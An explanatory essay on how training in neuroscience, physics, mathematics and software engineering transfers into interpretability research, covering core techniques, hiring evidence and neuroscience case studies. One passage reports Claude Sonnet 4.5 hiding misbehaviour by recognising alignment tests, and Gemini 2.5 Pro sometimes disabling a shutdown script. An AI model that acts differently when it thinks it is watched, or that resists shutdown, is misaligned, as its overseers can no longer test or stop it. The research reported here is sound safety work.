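# Prior disciplines that transfer into interpretability research

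## What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of trained neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the specific internal steps behind a behaviour, ideally an algorithm that a person could write down. Many interpretability researchers trained in another field, such as neuroscience, physics, pure mathematics, theoretical computer science or software engineering.

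### What a language model computes

Most current research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every candidate for the next piece. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, and brings in a blend of their contents in those proportions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what has gathered there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

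h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′),

where h(ℓ−1) is the vector on entry and h′ is the same vector once attention has added its share. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into scores for the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries in the network's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and a layer's activations form a vector. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record every activation.

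A neural network is hard to understand even when all its numbers are available. Engineers write the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts billions of weights to improve the network's predictions, but nobody writes the steps that the finished network carries out. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The finished network has no variable names, comments or division into functions. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A single coordinate in the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get the same outputs.

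### Finding and testing a "happy" direction

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applies several of the field's techniques to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream as the model processed each story, averaged it over all tokens from the fiftieth onwards, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result for "happy" is a vector, which one can picture as a direction in the space of possible activations.

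Happy stories may share traits other than happiness, and the vector could have picked up any of them. To reduce that risk, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. If the remaining vector does track happiness, then happiness is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction.

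The team then tested the vectors on text that had not been used to make them. Each vector responded most strongly to passages that showed its own emotion. Passing the happy vector directly through the output matrix raised the scores of "excited" and "excitement" and lowered those of "silence" and "anger". The team also wrote messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had just taken. The readings shifted with the dose, so the vectors respond to more than vocabulary.

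These checks use the vector as a probe. A probe is usually a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, but here they measure how far the activations point along the vector instead. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues repeated the extraction in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026). The main axis of variation among their emotion vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, against 0.81 in Claude. The match was near zero in the first half of Apertus's layers, while in Gemma it peaked early and then faded. A second axis, for how agitated or calm an emotion is, was much clearer when Gemma had written the stories than when Apertus had. They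 left steering for later work, so their results show only that the information is present.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding a "blissful" vector at the tokens that named an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering tracked each vector's earlier correlation with the model's choices (r = 0.85). This is evidence that the model uses what these vectors represent when it chooses, but, as Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly, it is not evidence that the model feels anything.

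Two other standard interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the network to see what changes. For example, researchers could subtract the happy component from every activation and read the replies. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers could run the model on "My daughter took her first steps today" and on "My dog died this morning", copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the reply turns cheerful. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers account for the difference in tone. Self-repair can make the results of both methods harder to interpret. When researchers knock out one component, later ones may compensate, so a component that mattered can appear unimportant.

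### From directions to mechanisms

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features without first having to think of a concept to look for, such as happiness. The reason for using them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features share neurons and interfere with each other. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

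The autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to approximate each activation vector h as Dz. The columns of D form a large learned dictionary of directions, and the entries of z are the amounts of each direction used. In the basic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entries of z, which drives most of them to zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a dictionary entry is active and proposes a label for it. The resulting labels may not include a given concept, such as happiness.

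A list of features doesn't explain how the network computes with them. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The textbook example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head writes information about the previous token into each position. A later-layer head uses this to find the position after the earlier B, and raises the score of the token there. Researchers worked this out in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. This is a toy model, meaning a small network or task built to isolate one phenomenon. Toy models are also convenient for studying grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training data to solving unseen cases. For the happy direction, a circuit would connect the words "first steps" to the rise in the vector, and the vector to the warmth of the reply.

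### Five kinds of task

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. The daily work cuts across those stages and falls into five tasks that draw on rather different training.

- Designing experiments. Someone chose the neutral transcripts, and someone thought of changing only the dose. The skill lies in seeing what else could have produced the result.
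- Building simplified models. A researcher strips a phenomenon down to a network or a set of equations small enough to understand, and then has to show that the large model behaves in the same way.
- Recovering an algorithm. The goal is an exact statement of the procedure, as with the repeated sequence, and not only a list of the parts involved.
- Establishing limits and guarantees. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that finding a circuit which reproduces a behaviour does not make it *the* circuit, since others can give the same outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) works on the positive side, with a criterion under which a simpler representation is guaranteed to yield a better explanation, in a formally defined sense. Such work has to supply its own definitions: according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep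 Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal account of what a mechanistic description is.
- Building and debugging tools. Every experiment above needs code that records or changes the right activations at the right layer and token. A patch applied to the wrong layer still returns a number.

### Two aims

Researchers disagree about the aim of interpretability, and which of these tasks matters most depends on that aim. Some try to reverse-engineer a network as completely as possible, which is called ambitious interpretability. Others, who practice pragmatic interpretability, try to answer particular practical questions, mostly about safety, and accept partial understanding.

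Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, moved from the first to the second. He discussed the change in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, gives the full reasons, and Nanda summarized them in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

Researchers were disappointed that near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made causal tests harder to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of sampled text and calls to outside tools, which are much harder to trace than a single prediction.

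The team also found it easy to fool itself. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few dictionary entries, but it was unclear what a better score meant. The team learned more from a concrete test of whether classifiers built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. It had predicted that they would, and it was largely wrong. So the team now asks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal with future ones.

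In some cases, partial understanding was enough. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. In Google DeepMind's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. Without examining the model's internals, the researchers read its written reasoning, suspected confusion between two instructions, and rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority. The model then complied every time.

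Some researchers still defend the ambitious aim, including Gao (2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* first argues that understanding a model's internals helps when its outward behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether it is scheming. Gao compares working from behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values, whereas a real debugger exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know about. The second argument is that understanding is more durable, because future systems will probably look very different from today's and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

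Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has proposed, but weaker tests leave plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model identifies the indirect object of a sentence using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, but their explanation left out the MLPs. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (an attention head in the older circuit has 64 channels). The comparison is somewhat favourable to the newer work, because its circuits come from models trained from scratch to have mostly zero weights. Gao acknowledges this difference and expects the technique to extend to existing models. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because such training takes substantially more compute and it remains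 hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

One commenter replied to Gao that a model inherits much of the world's detail, more than any human can hold, and that someone who settles for good partial answers has effectively become a pragmatist. By contrast, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning for impact steers people away from the curiosity behind great discoveries, and that Newton could hardly have said in advance what mechanics would be useful for. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

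The pragmatists have the better record on current models, and the test-awareness case is hard to dispute. But it doesn't address Gao's worry that simple tools will give an answer and nobody will be able to tell whether it is right. It is unclear whether exact methods will work on large models soon enough to help with that problem, and Google DeepMind itself calls ambitious work one of several bets.

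Google DeepMind leaves toy models and very small language models off its list of robustly useful settings, and wants a more convincing justification for studying them. Gao sees rigorous work on small models as the way towards larger ones. A newcomer who prefers small, exact cases may therefore find that preference valued on one team and have to defend it on another. Pragmatic researchers put more weight on quick experiments, fair comparison with simple methods, and patient reading of what a model wrote.

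### What transfer means

Transfer means using a skill or habit from one field in another, whether that helps or misleads. Knowledge, methods and habits can each transfer without the others.

Sparse autoencoders adapt a method from neuroscience and signal processing. Neuroscientists had proposed that brains represent information with a few active elements out of many. In the 1990s, researchers used that principle to decompose natural images and found that the resulting pieces resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Signal processing developed similar mathematics. The older algorithms usually search for a new code for every signal, which is too slow for a language model's activations, so a sparse autoencoder trains an encoder to produce the code in one step. Researchers can use the result without knowing any neuroscience, and expertise in the visual cortex isn't enough to train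 a sparse autoencoder.

Habits are harder to notice because people bring them from their earlier fields without deciding to. In much of machine learning, working to improve an agreed score is a sound habit. That also fairly describes what Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders in 2024, when the scores improved but the team learned little about what the method was good for. The same researchers admit to a bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques, even where a plain prompt would do.

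There are three kinds of evidence about how well other disciplines transfer into interpretability research. Hiring teams' statements show what employers look for. People who changed fields can say what they found useful, but not how they would have done with different training. Trials of a discipline's methods on real neural networks show whether the methods work there, but are much weaker evidence about how people trained in that discipline will do.

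## How hiring teams judge people from other fields

When Anthropic's interpretability team was recruiting in 2023, it told applicants that most of its members had earlier careers in physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization or software engineering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a blog post written to attract engineers, listed the same six fields but not how many people came from each. The team had 18 members by then, so the average was at most about three people per field.

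Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, and reported that the team had hired ten people in 2023. In a field this small, a single hire can add a discipline to the list, and we can conclude little from a discipline's absence. Theoretical computer science is on neither list, for example, but the team may have counted theorists as mathematicians, or may never have had a strong one apply. Physics may be listed partly because of social ties, since three of Anthropic's seven founders had physics doctorates and people tend to recruit those they know.

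In its 2023 message, the team told people not to let inexperience stop them. But it wanted both deep scientific or engineering experience and some real engagement with interpretability, so a successful career elsewhere wasn't enough. Applicants could show that engagement by, for example, replicating a published result or running their own experiments.

### Anthropic's two job postings

Anthropic advertises separately for research scientists and research engineers. The table compares its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* listing as of March 2026 with its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listing as of May.

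| | Research Scientist | Research Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Main experience | A strong record of scientific research, in any field | 5–10+ years of building software |
| Interpretability work | Some | None, but curiosity about the research |
| Programming | Familiarity with Python | High proficiency in at least one language, and productive in Python |
| Education | Bachelor's degree in a related field, or equivalent experience | Bachelor's degree, or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience |
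| Main duties | Developing methods, running experiments, analysing features and circuits, building infrastructure for experiments | Building training and inference systems, removing bottlenecks, making research tools, supporting safety audits |
| Temperament | Comfortable with messy experimental science; likes writing up results, even null ones | Comfortable with ambiguity; quick to learn unfamiliar parts of a system |
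| Evidence in the application | A link to publications or other research outputs | The applicant's proudest technical achievement, and the work most relevant to interpretability |
| Annual salary | $350,000–850,000 | $315,000–560,000 |

The words "in any field" matter most to someone changing disciplines. Anthropic used them in July 2023 and has not changed a word of its criteria for scientists since. But in the same line, Anthropic also asks for some work on interpretability, so a physicist with ten papers on superfluids and no interpretability project meets only half of it. On the application form, Anthropic tells people who have no research outputs to apply for the engineering job instead. A new mathematics graduate with no publications and no years in software fits neither job description, although Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

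The requirements for engineers have changed more. In January 2026 Anthropic wanted some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and the first duty it listed was to implement and analyse experiments. By May it had dropped that duty and said that applicants needed no research experience. The job was now mostly to build and maintain the systems that researchers use. Anthropic explained that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck as the research matured. It still asked applicants why they wanted to join the interpretability team in particular, and said that it preferred specific engagement with the team's agenda to a general interest in AI.

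Anthropic's engineer and scientist jobs have also become more distinct. In 2023 Anthropic told applicants that it had no boundary between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. That sentence is missing from the 2026 postings, though scientists must still write code and see engineering as part of research. In January 2026 Anthropic offered scientists and engineers the same salary range, and by March the top of the scientists' range was $290,000 higher. An experienced programmer could therefore apply in May without any research background, but the job involved less research than the one Anthropic had advertised in January.

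Anthropic refers would-be scientists to "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", a short guide by Sam Zimmerman in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Zimmerman writes that engineers usually need to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the difficulties of basic science. Academics often have little experience of large, complicated codebases or of fast research in teams. Zimmerman suggests that they practise writing clean, reasonably fast code, and that they fix bugs or add tests in mature open-source projects, where experienced developers will give them feedback.

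This guide covers neuroscientists, physicists and mathematicians in a single section. Together with the "in any field" criterion, this suggests that Anthropic mainly distinguishes between people who have done research and people who have built software. A researcher's scientific field seems to matter less, at least for getting an application read.

Smaller organisations don't separate the scientist and engineer roles so sharply. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, says that "researcher" at such places means some blend of the two. The lead's own background, a doctorate in combinatorics followed by a couple of years as a software engineer at startups, is good preparation for that kind of job.

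### Nanda on evidence that is hard to fake

Nanda, who hires for the Google DeepMind team, describes hiring as uncertain because managers have little information about each applicant. Every applicant also tries to look like a perfect fit, so managers have to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. In Nanda's view, the best evidence is good research that the applicant has finished and made public. If that record is good enough, interviews may serve only to rule out serious problems and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments.

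A finished project is useful evidence because producing one takes several skills, all of which Nanda looks for. The applicant had to turn an idea into concrete experiments, know the literature well enough to avoid repeating it, and doubt the results enough to test them properly. Productivity and conscientiousness also matter a great deal, but they are very hard to judge in an interview, so managers have to infer them from a public record or from the opinion of someone they trust.

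Peer review matters less in mechanistic interpretability than in most academic subfields, so a preprint or even a blog post can count in an applicant's favour. Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. He thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and Anthropic likewise prefers scientists who write up null results. A neuroscientist with a long list of journal articles probably gains more from one good project on a neural network than from another article. Nanda hopes that experience in other fields will help researchers learn faster than beginners, but warns that they should expect to relearn at least some of their instincts.

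One of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down seemingly promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. Being able to write a quick experiment in a notebook is often enough for independent work or an academic lab. But at a large company, hundreds of researchers may share one codebase, and a new hire has to navigate it, design complex software and write code that others can maintain. Language models can do much of the coding, but Nanda expects them to take longer to replace these deeper skills.

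Nanda's account is better evidence about what keeps people out than a list of team members' former fields, because it concerns people a team rejected. It also agrees with Zimmerman's advice to academics. But Nanda gives no counts and doesn't say which fields the rejected researchers came from. A mathematician who spent years on proofs and a physicist who spent them on large simulations would presumably face this problem to very different degrees.

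Applicants also have to find a team that wants their kind of work. According to Nanda, the interpretability startup Goodfire was looking in September 2025 for people to work on products and for others to do more fundamental research. A theoretical background could be a strength in the research jobs but nearly irrelevant in the product jobs.

### Two sets of interviews with employers

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has published two studies that cover a wider range of employers. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviews were anonymous, and the report gives a distilled consensus without attributing any overarching view to a person or organisation, so readers can't check how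 widely the interviewees shared a given opinion.

The study sorts researchers into three types according to how they work:

- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with current experiments. They choose what to test on the basis of their own high-level models, and most of them can also design and run the experiments.
- Iterators are empiricists who run many experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. The examples include Nanda and Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research.
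- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but contribute most by communicating and by managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators. Most of these organisations exist to pursue one connector's vision and have little need for a second connector. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted amplifiers, and several of them said that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Academics mainly wanted iterators too, but they rated connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations, and they valued work that links transformers to older ideas in AI.

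The study doesn't link these types to disciplines, for example by classing mathematicians and theoretical physicists as connectors and experimental neuroscientists as iterators. It adds that people's abilities tend to converge with experience. Still, the low demand for connectors could make it hard for a theorist to join a team by bringing a new framework from an old field. In 2024 most employers preferred someone who could make progress on the experiments they already had in mind.

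Almost all iterators had proved themselves in another field before they came to AI safety, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. Even so, someone hired from the general pool could need six months or more of further training. To identify good iterators, yams and colleagues suggest checking which of two postdocs with the same number of years in academia has more papers or code contributions of similar quality. This might work within a discipline, but it would be a poor way to compare a pure mathematician with an experimental biologist, since mathematicians usually publish fewer papers and have fewer co-authors.

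For MATS's second study, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS selected the organisations using its own understanding of the field, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The main finding was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations were hiring people who needed very little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

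Organisations had so little supervision to spare that they had to avoid hiring mistakes. Managers therefore relied most on having worked with someone directly, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. MATS found that this mattered more than credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references had little value because, in a remark MATS quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Nanda also complains about inflated references, especially in the United States.

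This puts people from other fields at a particular disadvantage. A neuroscientist's former supervisor may know their abilities better than anyone, but an interpretability team can't tell how much to trust the supervisor's praise. Completing a project with someone the team already knows would help such an applicant most. Nanda's advice to publish good research fits with this, because newcomers need a way to persuade a potential collaborator to work with them.

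MATS has a stake in the conclusion that references matter, since it provides supervised projects with mentors who can write references. But its interviewees also criticised that kind of programme, saying that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well under close supervision. Some asked for four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates.

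The 2025 interviewees also said the standard for engineers was rising. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accepted it and the team later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. The standard was already high in 2024, when yams and colleagues heard that many developers would risk being overwhelmed by the codebase of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's request for five to ten years of experience is consistent with both accounts.

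Demand for theorists may rise. In late 2025 employers still preferred iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more day-to-day experiments. If they are right, someone with a new theoretical approach could find more interest than the 2024 study suggests. These are only forecasts, though, and when a reader asked MATS how well the predictions in its earlier study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

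Both studies cover AI safety in general, not only interpretability, and the second also covers jobs in policy and governance. For its Winter 2025 programme, MATS reduced interpretability's share in favour of evaluations and work on overseeing and controlling AI systems. The high bar for engineering very probably applies to interpretability, because Nanda reports it independently. There is less reason to assume that the ranking of iterators over connectors also applies, because a team working out what counts as an explanation of a network may need conceptual work more than a team testing safeguards does.

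### What a comparison between fields would need

A list of team members' backgrounds includes only the people who were hired, so it doesn't show the hiring rate for each field. Suppose a team has three former physicists and three former neuroscientists. If 100 physicists and 15 neuroscientists applied, the team hired 3% of the physicists and 20% of the neuroscientists. If the applicant numbers were reversed, the rates would be too, but the list would be the same.

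Job postings are also advertisements. When Anthropic accepts a research record "in any field", a physicist learns that the team will consider the application, but not how likely it is to succeed. A company loses little by inviting too many people. A posting's specific requirements are more informative than its welcoming language, because they discourage some applicants the company might otherwise have attracted. So the request for prior interpretability work is probably a better guide to what Anthropic wants than its openness to every science.

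The later success of people who changed fields is also hard to interpret. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and has a PhD in physics, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that the programme's alumni are "overdetermined to be great researchers", and that many also succeed because they get references from top advisers. According to the 2024 study, MATS looked for applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there", because the skills take years to develop and its research phase lasted only ten weeks. If physicists do well after MATS, the reason could be their training in physics, the selection process or the references.

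Location also affects who gets these opportunities. Kidd advises people in the United States who want a technical job in AI safety to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they can meet established researchers and hear things that nobody publishes. Kidd acknowledges that not everyone can afford to move. A field whose graduates already live near San Francisco could therefore be well represented on a team for reasons unrelated to its methods.

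Comparing the performance of people already on a team would introduce another bias. A manager who is unsure about an unfamiliar background may demand more from applicants who have it. The few who are hired will then be exceptional and may outperform colleagues who trained in machine learning, but that wouldn't mean the average applicant from their old field would do the same.

A fair comparison of applicants from different fields would include everyone who applied, record their backgrounds before any decisions were made, and follow them through interviews, offers and later work. It would account for years of research, programming ability, earlier interpretability projects and references. Otherwise, physicists might appear to do better than mathematicians only because more of them had learned to program. The people judging the later work should apply the same standard to everyone, preferably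 without knowing their original fields.

Even sorting people by field is difficult. The research lead at Timaeus could count as a mathematician or a software engineer, and in a small sample a few such decisions could change the result. The sample would also have to be much larger than any one team. Suppose that 60% of people from one background do well and 40% from another. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a study would need nearly 100 people from each background. The total, almost 200 people, is about four times Anthropic's 2024 estimate of the number of full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability.

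Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety, can collect this evidence better than a single team can, because they take people from many fields and their staff can observe how those people work. Employers have already asked MATS for a standard mentor evaluation of each participant, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. If MATS kept those evaluations with a record of each person's previous field, it could compare backgrounds using a more direct measure than whether people found a job. It would still need to find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere.

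## Designing experiments and controls: coming from neuroscience

Researchers have tried many of neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, and even on a computer chip. These tests are more direct evidence than hiring records of what training in neuroscience adds to interpretability work. Neuroscientists study networks of living neurons mainly by recording from them and disturbing them. Interpretability researchers do much the same, so a neuroscientist will recognise many of their experiments. It takes longer to learn which laboratory precautions still matter for artificial networks.

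### Laboratory procedures and their counterparts

To find out what a cell responds to, a neuroscientist presents stimuli and counts the cell's electrical spikes. Plotting the firing rate against a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen, gives the cell's tuning curve. An interpretability researcher runs many texts through a model, records the activation of a neuron or dictionary entry on each, and usually reads the texts that produced the highest activations.

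These top-activating examples show only the peak of the tuning curve. An entry that peaks on legal contracts might respond more weakly to recipes and sermons, and someone who read only the top twenty texts would label it "contracts". A person trained to plot whole tuning curves would also sample the middle and bottom of the range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) ran a similar check by rescoring its labels on randomly chosen fragments alone, and concluded that the high scores were not an artefact of using top examples.

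Neuroscientists lesion a brain region to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and stimulate it electrically or optically to test whether activating it is enough to produce the behaviour. The equivalents in interpretability are ablation and steering. Both kinds of experiment need controls. In animal lesion studies, the control is a sham operation, which includes every step except the damage. For steering, it is adding a vector of the same length in a random direction. If a random vector also makes the model's replies gloomy, then gloomy replies are weak evidence that a "sadness" vector represents sadness.

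### What changes with complete access

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists ways an artificial network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue. They know the strength and sign of every connection, while neuroscientists are still mapping which cells connect. They can switch a neuron off, force it on or edit a single weight. The network never dies or changes, so anyone studying the image classifier InceptionV1 can examine the same neuron, number 447 in layer 4c, and confirm that it detects cars.

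Olah's comparison of numbers holds up less well today. The first visual area of the human brain has some 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network reuses the same weights at every position in the picture, so a small team could study each one. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 entries for just one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and nobody can read through that many by hand.

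Habits that make sense when data are scarce and noisy can waste effort on a network. A neuroscientist might show each of 50 images 20 times and average the responses to reduce noise. A model's activations are the same each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so those 1,000 runs would be better spent on 1,000 different texts. Neuroscientists also put great effort into inferring connections from correlated activity, but an interpretability researcher can change one activation and measure the effects downstream.

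Planning habits from neuroscience can also slow newcomers down. An animal experiment may take months to prepare, so it makes sense to refine the design and then extract everything possible from the data. But an ablation may take only minutes, so a newcomer who spends three weeks perfecting the first one could have run dozens of rough versions in that time and discovered that the question was wrong. Safety teams' preference for people who run many quick experiments probably reflects this difference in time.

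Repeating an experiment is still useful when something varies between runs, because results can differ across prompts, models, and copies of a model trained from different random initial weights. Even a precisely measured finding from one network is like a finding from one animal, in that it may not hold in others.

### The microprocessor study

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so the results could be checked against the right answer. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

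"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors from a simulated chip one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped some games and not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the games happened to need at different times. But the usual reasoning from lesions would label a few of them "Donkey Kong transistors" because removing them stopped only that game.

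The other methods had similar trouble:

- Some transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly related to it.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, found some real connections. In Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the chip's other registers.
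- Dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals with a few, picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

None of this produced the explanation an engineering textbook gives, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the right circuit. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not solve neuroscience's problem.

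In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording were careful about generalising from a chip to a brain. The same care is needed with a neural network, which nobody designed part by part. They also observed the chip only while it was starting games, and thought lesions would have revealed more if it had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to that. Sofroniew and colleagues, for instance, compared two prompts that differed only in the dose of a painkiller. The chip study is therefore a stronger warning against breaking parts at random during a complicated task than against ablation in general.

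### Selective neurons and misleading lesions

Neuroscientists have long been interested in cells that respond to one kind of thing, and such cells are easy to describe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons like this matter more in image classifiers. They adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

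Here μ_max is a neuron's average activation on the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

The team then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's errors on new images increased. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in errors was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others.

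*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a 2018 reply, reached a different conclusion by measuring accuracy on each class separately. It found that removing one unit often did serious harm to a few classes, which an overall average hides. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit cuts its accuracy on one class from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A neurologist would know to test a patient with a small brain injury on particular abilities, such as recognising faces, as well as on vision in general.

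Redundancy caused further confusion, because if two units do the same job, removing either one alone has no visible effect. When another group removed several units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos then pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that ablating a trained network shows only what the finished network relies on, not whether it needed to learn selective units. So they trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn selective units and sometimes work better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later qualified this, reporting that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

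A neuroscientist can take a practical lesson from this dispute. The lesion was easy to perform and nobody doubted the measurements, but the groups disagreed about what counted as damage and which question an ablation could answer.

Self-repair is another reason to distrust a lesion that seems to do nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the rest of the model react.

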